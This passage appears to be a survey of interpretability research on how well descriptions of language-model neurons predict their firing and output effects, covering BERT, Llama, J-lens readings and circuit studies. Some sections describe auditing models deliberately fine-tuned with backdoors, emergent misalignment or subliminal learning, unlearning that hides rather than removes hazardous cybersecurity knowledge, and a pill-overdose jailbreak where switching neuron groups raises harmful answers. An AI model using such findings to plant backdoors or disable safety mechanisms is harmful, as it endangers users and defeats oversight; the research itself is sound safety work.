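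Explainers usually read a neuron's strongest passages rather than a random sample, which can make a rare role harder or easier to find. If passages about tornadoes activate the neuron only weakly, they will never be among the 20 strongest, however much text the researcher searches. If they activate it more strongly than anything else, they may fill the list, and the rule will describe the rare role and miss the common one.

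Sampling separately from each part of the activation range reduces this risk. If a role accounts for one firing in 1,000, but all of its firings are among the strongest 1%, it accounts for one in ten of those. A random sample of 20 firings from that range then has an 88% chance of including at least one from that role.

Grouping firings by circuit, as Tigges and colleagues do, can separate two roles that look alike to a reader, but only if the sample includes both. Methods that don't rely on a sample may therefore be the best way to find rare exceptions. Friedman and colleagues found the effect of "twitter" on their web address feature by reading the weights, without needing a sampled example of it.

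A neuron's history can also suggest which inputs to test. Cammarata followed a neuron that at first detected the letters "iy", later "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who had only seen the finished neuron fire on "diy" might not think to test the full phrase.

The 92.2% ablation also can't show that rare roles are unimportant, because average loss counts each token equally. If switching off a role raised the loss by 5 on one token in a million, the model would predict those tokens much worse, but the average loss would rise by only 0.000005.

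### When the data change

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, the sentences from the question website Quora that most strongly activated neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates and reported historical events, and those from novels described characters taking something out of a pocket or briefcase.

The researchers then examined 25 randomly chosen neurons. In 80% of cases, two people both found a pattern in the ten sentences that activated a neuron most strongly, compared with 14% for ten random sentences. So the patterns were mostly real, but they varied by dataset, with an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across four datasets.

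This is partly because each dataset covers its own narrow part of the language. BERT also places similar sentences close together in its internal space, so the ten sentences furthest along a given direction are often neighbours and share a theme, whether or not the direction represents that theme. People's eagerness to find patterns probably contributed, since some annotators found far more patterns than others.

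To look for meanings that did hold across datasets, the researchers sorted the sentences by activation into five equal groups and looked for words whose frequency rose, or fell, at every step from the lowest group to the highest. Within a single dataset, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed one in all four datasets. This is still far more than chance would produce, so BERT does have some stable directions, but only about 6% to 8% of the trends found in any one dataset appeared in all four.

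This is a serious warning about rules based on one source, but it may apply less strongly to neurons in MLP blocks. The study's "neurons" are single entries in BERT's final summary vector for a sentence. Random directions in that vector showed patterns about as often as single entries did (82% against 80%). An MLP neuron has its own nonlinearity, which gives more reason to expect its activation to have a specific meaning. Bau and colleagues found that single neurons in AlexNet matched far more concepts than random mixtures of them did.

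*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) gives two reasons to think its results avoid the illusion. It studies only neurons that promote a particular next token, which should behave more consistently than other neurons. The prompts that most activated each neuron also came from at least two parts of The Pile, a large collection of datasets. Two sources are a better check than one, but neuron 221 would have looked different in a third. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum activation in only one kind of text, and it leaves lower activations for later work.

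Shone and Dunlap say that researchers moved away from neurons partly because explanations of them change with the dataset. Their three main findings from 2026 concern what neurons add to the residual stream, and none comes from testing the same rule on several datasets. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models*, a 2026 conference paper on Gemma and Llama models, is closer to the question. It requires a model's basic units to explain internal activity accurately and to remain clear when the text changes, and concludes that neither neurons nor learned features such as those of an SAE fully meet both requirements.

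Further training changes a model's neurons as well as their inputs. In their work on safety applications, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in several fine-tuned models with the same neuron in the original. They found that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons acquired in pretraining, which suggests that descriptions of the original model remain useful. This finding is better evidence that neurons keep their functions than that they still fire on the same inputs. Some of the fine-tuned models had a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. If existing neurons produce that behaviour, some of them presumably now fire in response to the trigger, which a rule written for the original model would not include.

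## Does a neuron affect the output in the way its description suggests?

Knowing when a neuron fires is not enough to know how it affects the output. The gate and up vectors control the firing, but the output vector is separate and need not relate to the same subject. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature that is active mainly on text about competition in business and finance, but promotes the concept of war. Someone who knew only when the feature fires might expect it to promote words about markets. If they also knew what it promotes, they could work out that it helps the model write phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war".

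The effect also depends on what later layers do with the neuron's output, so it is easiest to calculate when there are no later layers.

### Neurons in the last layer

In the language inference model that Mu and Andreas studied, the neurons feed directly into the three possible answers. Each neuron has one weight per answer:

score of an answer = sum over neurons of (activation × weight for that answer) + constant

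The neuron that fires mainly when "man" is in the premise but not in the hypothesis has a weight of 0.040 for "contradiction" and −0.046 for "entailment". Its activation was 29.31 on a pair of sentences about a guy pointing at a giant blackberry and a woman tearing down a giant display, so it raised the contradiction score by about 1.2 and lowered the entailment score by about 1.3. Because the model exponentiates the scores to get probabilities, this made contradiction about 12 times as likely, relative to entailment, as it would have been with the neuron off.

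The calculation is exact only because the activation is known. The formula for this neuron would have predicted no activation, since it includes "man" and the premise has "guy". So even when the neuron's effect on the output can be calculated exactly from its activation, a prediction of that effect can be no better than the prediction of whether the neuron fires.

Mu and Andreas used the formulas and the weights together to change the model's answers. They inserted words, or image patches in the case of the scene recognition model, that should activate or inhibit a chosen neuron, and the answers changed in the direction that the neuron's weights implied. For the "man" neuron, one might write the premise "A man is cooking" and the hypothesis "A person is cooking". The correct answer is entailment, but the formula predicts that the neuron will fire and push towards contradiction. (This pair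 is invented.)

The formulas also help predict where the language inference model makes mistakes. The better a short formula fitted a neuron, as measured by IoU, the less accurate the model tended to be when that neuron was active (correlation −0.60). Mu and Andreas argue that a rule about a few words is too simple for the task, so a neuron that follows one closely is relying on a shortcut. In the image model, where the concepts were things like beds and towers that do help to identify a scene, the correlation was positive (0.31).

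### Reading an output vector

In a transformer, most neurons have many layers after them, and their output vectors point in directions of the residual stream rather than at answers. The simplest way to read such a vector is the multiplication described earlier, a projection that ignores the later layers and treats the vector as if it were the model's final state:

token scores = W · norm(v)

Here v is the output vector, norm is the rescaling that the model applies to its final state, and W is the matrix that scores each possible next token. The calculation requires no input text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared it with a more direct method, which forces the neuron to a high activation on 32 short random passages and records which tokens' scores change most on average. This second method includes the effects of later layers, but it may push the neuron to a value it never reaches in normal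 use.

Shone and Dunlap, at Anthropic, used a third method, the J-lens (short for Jacobian lens). It adds one step to the first formula:

token scores = W · norm(J · v)

The matrix J estimates how a small change to the residual stream at the neuron's layer alters the final state, averaged over many texts. An effect that occurs only in particular contexts mostly averages out. For instance, if v means "spider", it may lead to "eight" when the question is about legs, but the averaged effect should be closer to "spider". The J-lens therefore describes what the neuron tends to make the model output, and may be wrong about a specific prompt. Because J estimates the effect of small changes, the J-lens may also be wrong about very strong activations.

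There is good evidence that J-lens readings correspond to something the model uses. *No Space Like J-Space*, by thezvi, summarises the experiments in the Anthropic paper that introduced the J-lens. When the researchers replaced "France" with "China" in the part of the residual stream that the J-lens can read, the model changed its answers about the capital, language, continent and currency together. Changes to the rest of the residual stream usually made no difference to the reasoning tested. But when they removed the readable part entirely, the model stayed coherent and kept most of its abilities, though it lost some that depend on abstraction, such as translation. A lot of routine processing must therefore happen outside the readable part, and a neuron that contributes to it could have an important effect but no meaning that the J-lens can read.

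The method may also not suit every model. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the J-lens did worse than the simpler projection in all 11 layers tested. One measure was the rank each method gave the correct answer among the model's roughly 50,000 tokens. The J-lens ranked it around 11,000th at the first layer and around 400th at the ninth, and reached single digits only at the last, where the simpler projection was almost perfect. Fitting the lens again on 150 passages barely changed the result. However, 150 passages is a small sample for estimating an average over all kinds of text, and GPT-2 is much weaker than today's models. The test also applied the lens to the model's whole internal state, not to the output vectors of single neurons. Still, a J-lens reading of a neuron is only a hypothesis about its effect until someone changes the neuron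 and looks at the output.

### The neuron that adds "John"

The sign of a neuron's activation matters as much as the tokens associated with its output vector. The "John" neuron mentioned earlier (neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) adds the name by subtracting its output vector, both for the password cracker and for the Gospel author. Shone and Dunlap found that its gate is open (gate·x is positive) only when its activation is negative, so its strong effects should all come from negative activations.

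A reader could misinterpret this neuron in several ways. The automated description of when it fires would give no reason to expect the name "John". A reader who looked only at the tokens that the output vector promotes would wrongly conclude that the neuron makes "John" less likely. And a reader who saw the two prompts side by side would probably call the neuron polysemantic, because passwords and Gospels are unrelated, even though the neuron has the same effect on the output in both cases.

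How simple this makes the neuron depends on what one wants to predict. "Adds *John*" is a short, correct description of its effect on both prompts, but it doesn't help predict which other prompts will activate the neuron. Prompts about the Beatles or the kings of England are natural candidates, but the neuron may respond to neither. The description of the output has to be paired with a description of when the neuron fires, and together they are still a list of subjects unless those subjects have something in common besides the name.

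### Does a neuron's output have one meaning?

Shone and Dunlap also measured how often a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once, and found this in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This goes against what many people concluded from older work on polysemantic neurons. If a neuron that fires on citations, HTTP requests and Korean text pushed the model towards all of these subjects every time it fired, its effect would be very hard to describe, but the finding suggests that this is rare.

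The 1% covers only contributions that combine two clear but unrelated concepts at once. It excludes gated neurons that add one concept when their activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative, as well as neurons whose output vectors have no readable meaning. So it doesn't imply that the other 99% of contributions have a clear meaning. The figure also depends on a judgement about which concepts are unrelated. "John" could be one concept (a name) or two (a program and an apostle), and counting such cases as two would give a higher figure.

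Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers, and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of them. Earlier researchers had found that the way a model represents a concept seems to change from one layer to the next. If neurons' outputs changed meaning in the same way, the same output vector could mean one thing in layer 5 and another in layer 25, and its tokens would have to be worked out separately for each layer. Because outputs mostly keep their meaning, a neuron in the middle of the network can be read in much the same terms as one near the end, which makes prediction considerably easier.

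This may not hold in early layers. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that descriptions from the simple projection predicted effects less well in early layers and gradually improved in later ones. The two results are compatible if the early layers are the exceptions to "most", or if neurons there mainly have functions that don't correspond to any word. In either case, a list of promoted tokens is less reliable for an early neuron than for a late one.

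### Do descriptions of the output predict better?

Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a description predicts both what activates a neuron and how the neuron affects the output. They used 2,560 MLP neurons from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 80 per layer, and SAE features from three other models. GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions from the passages that activated the neuron most, from the tokens that the neuron promotes and suppresses most, or from several kinds of evidence together. The researchers identified those tokens either with the simple projection or by forcing the neuron to a high activation.

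Each description then faced two tests. In the input test, another model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, read the description and wrote five sentences that should activate the neuron and five that should not. The description passed if the first five had the higher average activation, so a useless description would pass about half the time. For the Llama neurons, the results were as follows:

| Evidence behind the description | Passed the input test |
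|---|---|
| Strongest passages | 85.6% |
| Strongest passages, best of many descriptions (Choi and colleagues) | 89.8% |
| Tokens from the projection | 71.2% |
| Tokens from forcing the neuron on | 74.0% |
| Strongest passages and projection | 86.7% |
| Strongest passages and forcing | 87.2% |
| All three kinds of evidence | 86.2% |

The third and fourth rows are perhaps the most informative. These descriptions were based only on the neurons' effects on the output, yet they predicted much better than chance which sentences would activate the neurons. Many neurons must therefore promote words related to the text that activates them, so a neuron's firing rule is some guide to its effect, though an unreliable one.

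Adding output evidence to the strongest passages improved the input score by less than two points, and each figure has a margin of error of more than one point. Choi and colleagues' descriptions, which came from inputs alone, scored higher than any of the combinations. Their method selects the description that best predicts activations, so it had an advantage on this test. Choosing carefully among many descriptions therefore helped more than output evidence in predicting when a neuron fires. The combinations brought larger gains for SAE features. In Gemma-2, they scored 6 to 10 percentage points higher than the best single method on both tests.

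The output test measured whether a neuron's description predicts its effect on the model's output. The researchers held the neuron at a high activation, using four different strengths, while the model continued three open-ended prompts such as "I think". They did the same for two other randomly chosen neurons or features. A judge model then read the description and all three sets of texts, and had to pick the set produced with the described neuron. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

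On this test, descriptions based on output tokens generally beat those based on activating passages, and descriptions that used all three kinds of evidence did best. Combining evidence about inputs and outputs therefore improves prediction overall, most clearly for a neuron's effect on the output. But scores in MLP layers reached only 45% to 50%, compared with about 66% for features of the residual stream. If the judge guessed whenever it did not recognise the right texts, a score of 45% to 50% means that it recognised them in about a fifth of cases.

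Some of this is probably due to the test. One neuron among hundreds of thousands changes the residual stream only a little, so its effect may not show up in 25 tokens of text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also acknowledge that the test is noisy and that they did not distinguish concepts a feature promotes from concepts it suppresses. This distinction matters particularly for gated neurons. Holding the "John" neuron at a high positive activation would make "John" less likely, the reverse of the neuron's normal effect, and the judge would have to match a description to texts in which the word was missing.

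For 100 SAE features whose descriptions had passed both tests, the researchers read the input and output descriptions and compared them. In 41% the two were similar. In 23% the output description was a more general version of the input description, and in another 23% the two had to be combined to make sense of the feature. One such feature is active on references to political events and promotes words for days, weeks and months, so it may help the model to date those events. In the remaining 13% the two had no clear connection. That share could well be higher among features in general, because this sample included only features with good descriptions.

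Output descriptions can also help find inputs that searching text misses. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 SAE features that had seemed "dead", meaning that no passage in the available data activated them. They used the promoted and suppressed tokens to make as many as 1,600 prompts per feature, and activated 62% of the residual stream features and 9% of the MLP features. Usually one of the listed tokens at the start of a text was enough. With so many attempts per feature, this is a lenient test and doesn't show that the descriptions were accurate, but it does show that a rule written only from observed firings can miss inputs that could be found from the output vector.

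Later work has improved on these combinations. Avrahamy and colleagues split each neuron's weights into parts that each correspond to a narrow group of tokens, then merge the descriptions of the parts. In head-to-head comparisons with descriptions from Choi and colleagues, and with descriptions from a combination like that of Gur-Arieh and colleagues, theirs won two to three times as often as they lost. A win rate only shows which of two descriptions is better, and both could still be poor. But the result further suggests that the weights contain information about a neuron that the passages that activate it most strongly don't.

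### Choosing neurons by their descriptions

If descriptions capture what neurons do, people should be able to use them to pick neurons for a purpose. Shone and Dunlap tried this with open models in the second of their two posts. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons using the passages that activated them most, their automated descriptions and their J-lens readings. The method involved no training or labelled examples.

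Shone and Dunlap first used the chosen neurons as detectors, flagging a text as harmful when the neuron fired. These detectors generally did better than searching for keywords or similar text, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Their advantage over keyword search suggests that the neurons respond to harmful content in wordings that the keyword list doesn't include. It is unsurprising that the trained classifiers usually did better, because they learn where the person labelling the examples drew the line between harmful and harmless. A neuron that the model developed for predicting text won't necessarily separate texts in the same place.

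Shone and Dunlap then added the neurons' output vectors to the residual stream to steer the model, and changed its behaviour about as well as trained methods did. By contrast, Huang and colleagues found in 2023 that swapping the activations of neurons chosen by their descriptions mostly had no more effect than swapping random ones. One important difference is that GPT-4's 2023 descriptions covered only when a neuron fires, while Shone and Dunlap also selected neurons by what the neurons write to the residual stream. Another is that steering adds the output vector whether or not the neuron would have fired, and often more strongly than the neuron would. Successful steering is therefore evidence that the vector has the effect its interpretation suggests, but not that the neuron produces this effect in ordinary use. The 73% recovery that Tigges and colleagues report is closer to evidence about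 ordinary use, because they put simulated activations back through the neuron's own output vector.

The last use was auditing, which means looking for behaviour that a model's developer doesn't know about. Shone and Dunlap worked with models that researchers had deliberately fine-tuned to have a hidden problem. Some had backdoors. Others showed emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general, or subliminal learning, where a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the text never mentions it. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron with its counterpart in the original model and found neurons behind the trained behaviour, which helped an auditor find that behaviour. They also built methods that look for such behaviour using only the weights.

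Descriptions don't need to be as accurate for auditing as they do for prediction. An auditor with a list of changed neurons can read what each one promotes, guess at the hidden behaviour and try prompts that should bring it out. If a description is wrong, the auditor wastes some prompts, but a correct one can lead to a trigger that random testing would almost never find. The risk is that the auditor will overlook neurons like the one for "John", because the description of when it fires gives no reason to examine it.

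## Can rules for many neurons be combined to predict what the model will do?

A language model's score for a possible next token depends on thousands of neurons. Forecasting these scores from rules alone would require predicting the effects of all these neurons and how later layers respond to their sum. Tests of single neurons leave most of this out. For example, when Tigges and colleagues repaired 73% of the restorable damage with simulated activations, they simulated one neuron while the rest of the model computed its real activations, whereas a forecast would be subject to the combined errors of all the rules.

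### How errors in the rules add up

Suppose that 1,000 neurons contribute to a token's score, and that each rule's estimate of its neuron's contribution has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the total error has a standard deviation of √1,000, or about 32. Now suppose that each rule also overestimates the contribution by 0.1 on average. Someone checking a single rule would hardly notice this bias, because the random error is ten times as large. But the biases don't cancel, so they add 1,000 × 0.1 = 100 to the total error.

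| Neurons | Typical random error of the sum | Error from the shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 316 | 10,000 |

The dense Gemma 3 models that inneratom-ai tested needed between 14,000 and 286,000 neurons per token to stay close to their normal loss. With that many neurons, even a tiny shared bias matters more than the random errors. A shared bias is likely because the same explainer usually writes all the rules and the same judge applies them. However, the biases add up fully only if the neurons promote the same token; otherwise, overestimating all of them spreads the error over many scores.

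Whether an error of 32 is serious depends on the true sum. If each of the 1,000 neurons adds 0.2 to the right token's score, the sum is 200, and the forecast is roughly correct even though each rule's error is five times as large as its neuron's contribution. If half of the neurons add 0.2 and the other half subtract it, the true sum is zero and the forecast is useless. Poor rules can give a good forecast when the neurons mostly change the score in the same direction, but not when the output depends on a small difference between large opposing totals.

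Later layers can amplify an error. Suppose an error in an early layer raises gate·x by 1 in a later neuron whose up·x is 5. The neuron's activation changes by about 0.35 if gate·x rises from −4 to −3, but by about 5.35 if it rises from 3 to 4, and the neuron passes this larger error on to the layers after it.

Other parts of the network can make an error smaller. Each layer rescales the residual stream to a standard size before using it, so an error that makes the whole vector too long has little effect. The depletion neurons that Gerstner and Schütze describe remove some of a direction that is already present, so they may also remove part of an overestimate. If the model always picks the token with the highest score, an error changes its choice only when the error is larger than that token's lead over the next.

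A model's answer usually has many tokens, though, and each token depends on the ones before it. If a forecast is right for 99% of tokens and its errors are independent, it has only a 37% chance of getting a 100-token answer entirely right. Many of the errors would be harmless differences in wording, but an error on a single word such as "not" can reverse the meaning.

### Replacing a whole layer with simulated activations

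The most direct way to test many rules together is to put all their predictions into the model at once. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, did this for one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. They trained a transcoder, a wider network that imitates an MLP block but has only a few active units at a time, and used its units instead of the model's own neurons. The transcoder had 32,768 units, of which 32 were active on each token.

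A language model wrote a one-sentence explanation of each unit from text that activated it. Llama 3 8B then used each explanation to predict, on a scale from 0 to 10, how active the unit would be on the last token of a passage. This took about 327 million predictions for 10,000 passages. Paulo and Belrose replaced the real activations with these predictions and measured how well the model being studied still predicted text.

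With all the units simulated, the loss was about the same as with the transcoder's output set to zero, so the explanations preserved almost none of what the transcoder contributed. The loss matched that of an early version of Pythia that had seen only 10% to 15% of the training data. Some of the increase in loss came from the transcoder itself, since even with its real activations the model was only about as good as a version trained on 25% of the data.

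The main cause was false alarms. A judge that wrongly predicts activity in just 1% of silent units will produce about 330 false alarms per token, ten times the number of real activations. To produce only as many false alarms as there are real activations, it would have to be correct for about 99.9% of silent units. Paulo and Belrose found that it was correct for roughly 80%, which means about 6,500 false alarms per token. Llama also greatly overestimated how often units would be strongly active, a shared bias that doesn't cancel out.

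Paulo and Belrose had already corrected for this bias to get a result as good as zeroing. For each unit, they rescaled the predictions so that high, low and zero values were about as common as in the real activations. This turned most of the false alarms into zeros, but also many correct predictions. Without the correction, the model performed as if it had barely been trained, and simulating even 20% of the units seriously harmed its performance. They based the correction on only 10,000 predictions per unit and expect a larger sample to improve the result.

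Replacing only the best-explained units with simulations did less damage than replacing randomly chosen units. But for any share of units, simulating them was at best slightly better than setting them to zero.

The descriptions that agents wrote in 2026 would probably do better, but nobody appears to have published the same test on a model's own neurons, simulating a whole layer at once from descriptions. The 73% recovery for strong activations of single neurons is a poor guide to the result, because a simulated layer would also need a value for every weak activation, even if that value is zero.

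### Circuits with a few hundred neurons

Forecasting would be much easier if only a few neurons mattered for a given behaviour. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for such neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, which has more than 450,000. Their main task was subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is", and after "The parent" it should prefer "is". For each neuron, they estimated its share in this preference:

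attribution = (activation on the prompt − activation on the contrasting prompt) × (change in the preference per unit of activation)

They calculated the second factor with RelP, a method that treats each nonlinearity as a fixed multiplier, set to the value it has on that prompt. RelP needs one backward pass through the model. The usual method, Integrated Gradients, averages over several intermediate activations. It took ten passes here and was less accurate.

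Arora and colleagues selected the neurons with the highest attribution on 300 pairs of sentences and tested them on 40 held-out pairs. In the test, they set all the other neurons to their average activations and measured how much of the preference remained:

faithfulness = (preference with only the circuit − preference with all neurons averaged) / (preference of the full model − preference with all neurons averaged)

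A circuit of about 200 neurons had a faithfulness close to 1. Setting those 200 neurons to their average activations and leaving the rest unchanged almost eliminated the preference. Circuits of SAE features had to be about the same size. Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs partly because researchers compared them with the entries of the MLP block's output vector instead of the neurons inside the block. Circuits built from neurons were about 100 times smaller than those built from output entries, and switching to RelP closed the remaining gap with SAEs.

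So the circuits work on new sentences, although the held-out sentences followed the same four templates. The figure of 200 neurons is also consistent with the finding that models need tens of thousands per token on ordinary text, because Arora and colleagues set the other neurons to their averages, not to zero. Those neurons still supplied whatever the sentences had in common, including the fact that a verb comes next, so the 200 only had to determine whether the verb was singular or plural.

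For a second task, the researchers asked the chat version of the model for the capital of the state containing a given city. On the question about Dallas, they found 257 important neurons and picked out 23 whose descriptions seemed especially meaningful. These formed six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". The researchers multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's supposed role. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capital of another state. This is good evidence that the groups matter, but the researchers chose the neurons by hand and chose a separate factor for each group, which made success more likely.

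The researchers found all of this by running the model on a prompt, recording its real activations and working out which ones had contributed to an answer they already knew. Even in the held-out agreement test, the model itself computed the activations of the 200 neurons. To forecast the model's behaviour, someone would have to use the descriptions to work out which neurons will fire on a new prompt and how strongly, then predict the answer before running the model.

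### Facts that depend on many neurons

In the capitals task, Arora and colleagues changed the answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 questions by adjusting a single neuron. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons. Both can be true, because the single neuron seems to control the kind of answer the model gives. Turning it down made the model answer "Texas", which suggests that the change disrupted how the model processed the request for a capital, not its information about where Dallas is.

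Shone and Dunlap also found that the neurons involved in a fact mostly represent concepts related to it, and that the model recalls facts through several such paths. This makes a forecast less sensitive to errors in the rules. Suppose 20 neurons each add 1 to the score of the right answer, and that answer leads by 12.5. A forecast that missed 12 of these neurons completely would still pick the right answer, with a lead of 0.5.

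But the same redundancy makes it harder to predict what will happen when someone changes the model. In this example, switching off one neuron or even 12 does not change the answer, but switching off 13 makes it wrong. To predict this, one would need to know how many neurons support the same answer, which even a perfect rule for one neuron would not show.

Finding the neurons that store a fact also doesn't guarantee that the model will state it. Shone and Dunlap examined models that developers had trained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge without removing it. In such a model, the descriptions of the neurons that store a fact could be correct, but a forecast based on them would still be wrong because another part of the network blocks the answer.

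### Predicting effects from descriptions of groups

A list of 257 neurons is still too long for a person to interpret easily. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates the interpretation by grouping neurons that respond to the same parts of the prompt and push the output in the same direction. One model writes a description of what activates each group and another of which next tokens the group promotes. A judge model then uses the second description to predict how much the group raises or lowers the score of each of the five most likely next tokens.

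For eight groups in the Dallas circuit, these predictions had an average correlation of 0.81 with the calculated effects, compared with 0.65 for descriptions by a human expert. Both did about equally well at predicting what activates a group (0.77 and 0.78).

This test comes closer to forecasting an output from descriptions than any of the tests on single neurons. But the judge predicts each group's contribution separately, and nobody added up the predictions to check whether they gave the model's actual answer. The prompts were also the same ones the explainer had used to write the descriptions. The researchers then used this score to pick the best of 20 automated descriptions, which gave the automated descriptions an advantage over the expert's.

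Arora and colleagues also tried the method on a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do what its safety training should prevent. In the prompt, a user in a hurry mentions five leftover pills, and the model sometimes recommends taking them all at once. The researchers divided the neurons involved into 20 groups, switched groups off or doubled their activations, and counted how many of 50 answers gave harmful advice. Without any changes, 28% did.

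| Label of the group | Harmful answers, group off | Harmful answers, group doubled |
|---|---|---|
| pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |

Harmful advice became much more common without the first group, as its label implies. The other two groups did the opposite of what their labels imply. Switching off "safety deflection" eliminated harmful answers, and switching off "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled them. Doubling another group, "ridiculous-to-introductory", raised harmful answers to 90%, one of the largest effects, which could not have been predicted from its label. Each label is a short summary of the longer descriptions, which may be more informative. Still, someone who relied on the labels to make this model safer could easily have switched off the wrong group.

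The same paper shows that a forecast has to cover more than the latest token. In all but the first three layers, the eight preceding tokens are not enough to explain why a neuron fires. More than half of the time, the first-layer neuron that contributes most to a token is at an earlier position in the text. Errors in the rules at those earlier positions would therefore affect the forecast too.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) describes a real forecasting test for the explanations that language models give of their own answers. An observer sees a model's answer to one question and predicts its answer to a similar one, once with the explanation and once without. If the explanation is faithful, the observer should predict more accurately with it. There seems to be no published test of this kind for neuron descriptions. Such a test would need to include predictions made without the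 descriptions, since anyone who knows that Austin is the capital of Texas can predict the answer about Dallas without looking at any neurons. The descriptions would have to help on prompts where the model's answer is surprising, as in the pills example.

### Rules that predict the output directly

One can look for rules that predict the output directly from neuron activations, instead of describing each neuron and adding up the effects. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) presents a tool that learns rules of the form "if these neurons have these activations, the network will give this answer". The tool records a layer's activations on many inputs and trains a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the activations, to predict the answer. Each path through the tree that leads to only one answer in the training data becomes a rule.

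Their main example is a small network that recognises handwritten digits. After two convolutional layers, it has a layer of 32 neurons and a last layer of ten. Three of its rules did as follows on held-out images:

| The rule predicts | What the rule depends on | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| a correct "2" | 15 neurons in the 32-neuron layer, on or off | 94.7% | 18.4% |
| a correct "5" | values of the ten neurons in the last layer | 100% | 78.2% |
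| a mistake | values of a few neurons in the 32-neuron layer | 80% | 30% |

The first rule is usually right when it applies, but it covers less than a fifth of the correct 2s. The second looks excellent, but it probably comes close to restating the answer. The ten neurons in the last layer presumably hold the scores of the ten digits, and the rule requires the score for 5 to be high and the other scores to stay below certain limits. The third may be the most useful in practice because it can flag some of the network's mistakes in advance, although it misses most of them.

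Applying any of these rules requires first running the network up to the layer in question. Predicting the answer without running the network would also require descriptions that predict the neurons' states. For the first rule, 15 such predictions would all have to be right. If each were right 95% of the time and the errors were independent, all 15 would be right only 46% of the time.

Prophecy can also try to prove a rule. It records the range of each pixel and of each neuron in the layer across the training images that fit the rule. A solver called Marabou then searches these ranges for an input that gets a different answer. If the solver shows that none exists, the rule holds for every input within the ranges, including unseen images. If it finds a counterexample or runs out of time, Prophecy narrows the ranges, first to the layer's activations on a single image and finally to that image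 itself. This last proof always succeeds, but it guarantees no more than running the network on that image would show.

In *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues, 2026), the rules are conditions on the input, so they can be checked without running the network. Each rule comes with a proof that the network gives the same answer for every input that satisfies it. The method starts from one example and uses a solver to prove that the network cannot give any other answer for it. It then uses that proof to find a more general condition under which the same reasoning holds.

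For example, suppose a toy network answers "yes" when 2·ReLU(a) − ReLU(b) is greater than 1. For a = 2 and b = 1, the result is 3, so the answer is "yes", and both neurons are on. If the solver assumes that they stay on, it only has to deal with the formula 2a − b, and it can prove that the answer is "yes" whenever a and b are positive and 2a − b is greater than 1. This rule leaves out some inputs that also get a "yes", such as a = 2 and b = −5, where the second neuron is off. Fixing neurons speeds up the search but can make the rule cover fewer inputs, so Kolárik and colleagues fix only some neurons and suggest a likely state for others.

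They tested the method on networks for medical data and for images such as handwritten digits and traffic signs, including deep networks that earlier logic-based methods could not handle. The guarantee holds for every input in the region a rule covers, but that region may contain few of the inputs the network receives in practice. The proofs also assume exact arithmetic, while real networks round their numbers. The rules remain large and complex, so people need further tools, such as visualisations, to understand them.

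Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, leave the neurons out entirely and describe how the output depends on combinations of input parts. They divide a prompt into about ten words or phrases and hide every possible subset of them. They then fit the model's outputs with a sum:

output ≈ weights of the AND patterns whose parts are all visible + weights of the OR patterns with at least one visible part

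The output here measures how strongly the model favours a particular next token. For example, in a prompt about the capital of Texas, an AND pattern of "capital" and "Texas" might have a large positive weight for "Austin".

A prompt with ten parts has 1,024 versions and about twice as many possible patterns, so a perfect fit is not impressive in itself. But Zhang and colleagues found that few patterns matter. On average, between 10 and 79 had a noticeable weight, depending on the model, and the 100 largest accounted for 99.7% of the variation in the outputs. This held for image networks, a network for 3D shapes and language models with up to 14 billion parameters.

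These sums describe far larger models than the other two methods, but each sum covers only one input and its masked versions. Zhang and colleagues fitted the weights to all of those versions, so the 99.7% is not a held-out result either. Some patterns recur across inputs. For 50 photographs of faces with glasses, a list of the 100 most common patterns included, on average, 83% of the patterns that mattered for each face. For one hundred 3D models of motorbikes, the figure was 69%. A random list of 100 patterns would include about 10%.

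Such a list shows which combinations are likely to matter for a new input, but not how much weight each one has. To find the weights, Zhang and colleagues have to run the model on every masked version of the new input and on the complete input, whose output the forecast is supposed to predict. Each additional part doubles the number of runs, so a prompt split into 30 phrases would need more than a billion.

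## Is a short description of each neuron an account of how the network reasons?

Descriptions of neurons might explain how a model reaches its answers even though nobody can yet use them to predict those answers. Cammarata argues for this in the essay that started the 2026 dispute over polysemantic neurons. In his view, a network's own neurons and circuits are its natural building blocks, and researchers can study them without first training a second model, such as an SAE, to untangle them.

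### The case for neurons with one main job

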